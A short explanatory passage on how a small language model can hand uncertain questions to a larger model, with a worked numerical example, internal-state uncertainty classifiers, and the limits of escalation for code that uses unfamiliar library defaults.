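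Suppose a small model can answer 200 of 1,000 obscure questions, and a large model can answer half of the other 800. If the small model guesses wrongly on 90 percent of those 800, it hands over only 80, and the pair answers 240 correctly. If it guesses wrongly on 3 percent, it hands over 776, and the pair answers 588 correctly.

Caution also does less harm in a team than on a test such as Li's, because each unnecessary refusal only adds the cost of a call to the larger model.

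Even when a model guesses, its internal state may contain a signal that could trigger escalation. A developer who runs an open model could detect that signal with a classifier like Aijaz and colleagues', but a user of a closed model has no access to the internal state.

Neither method is likely to help with the library that drops rows by default, because a small model that has never encountered that default has no basis for flagging its code. The developer could instead have the large model review all scripts that use a rare library, whether or not the small model flags them. This would work only if the large model had learned about the default or looked it up.
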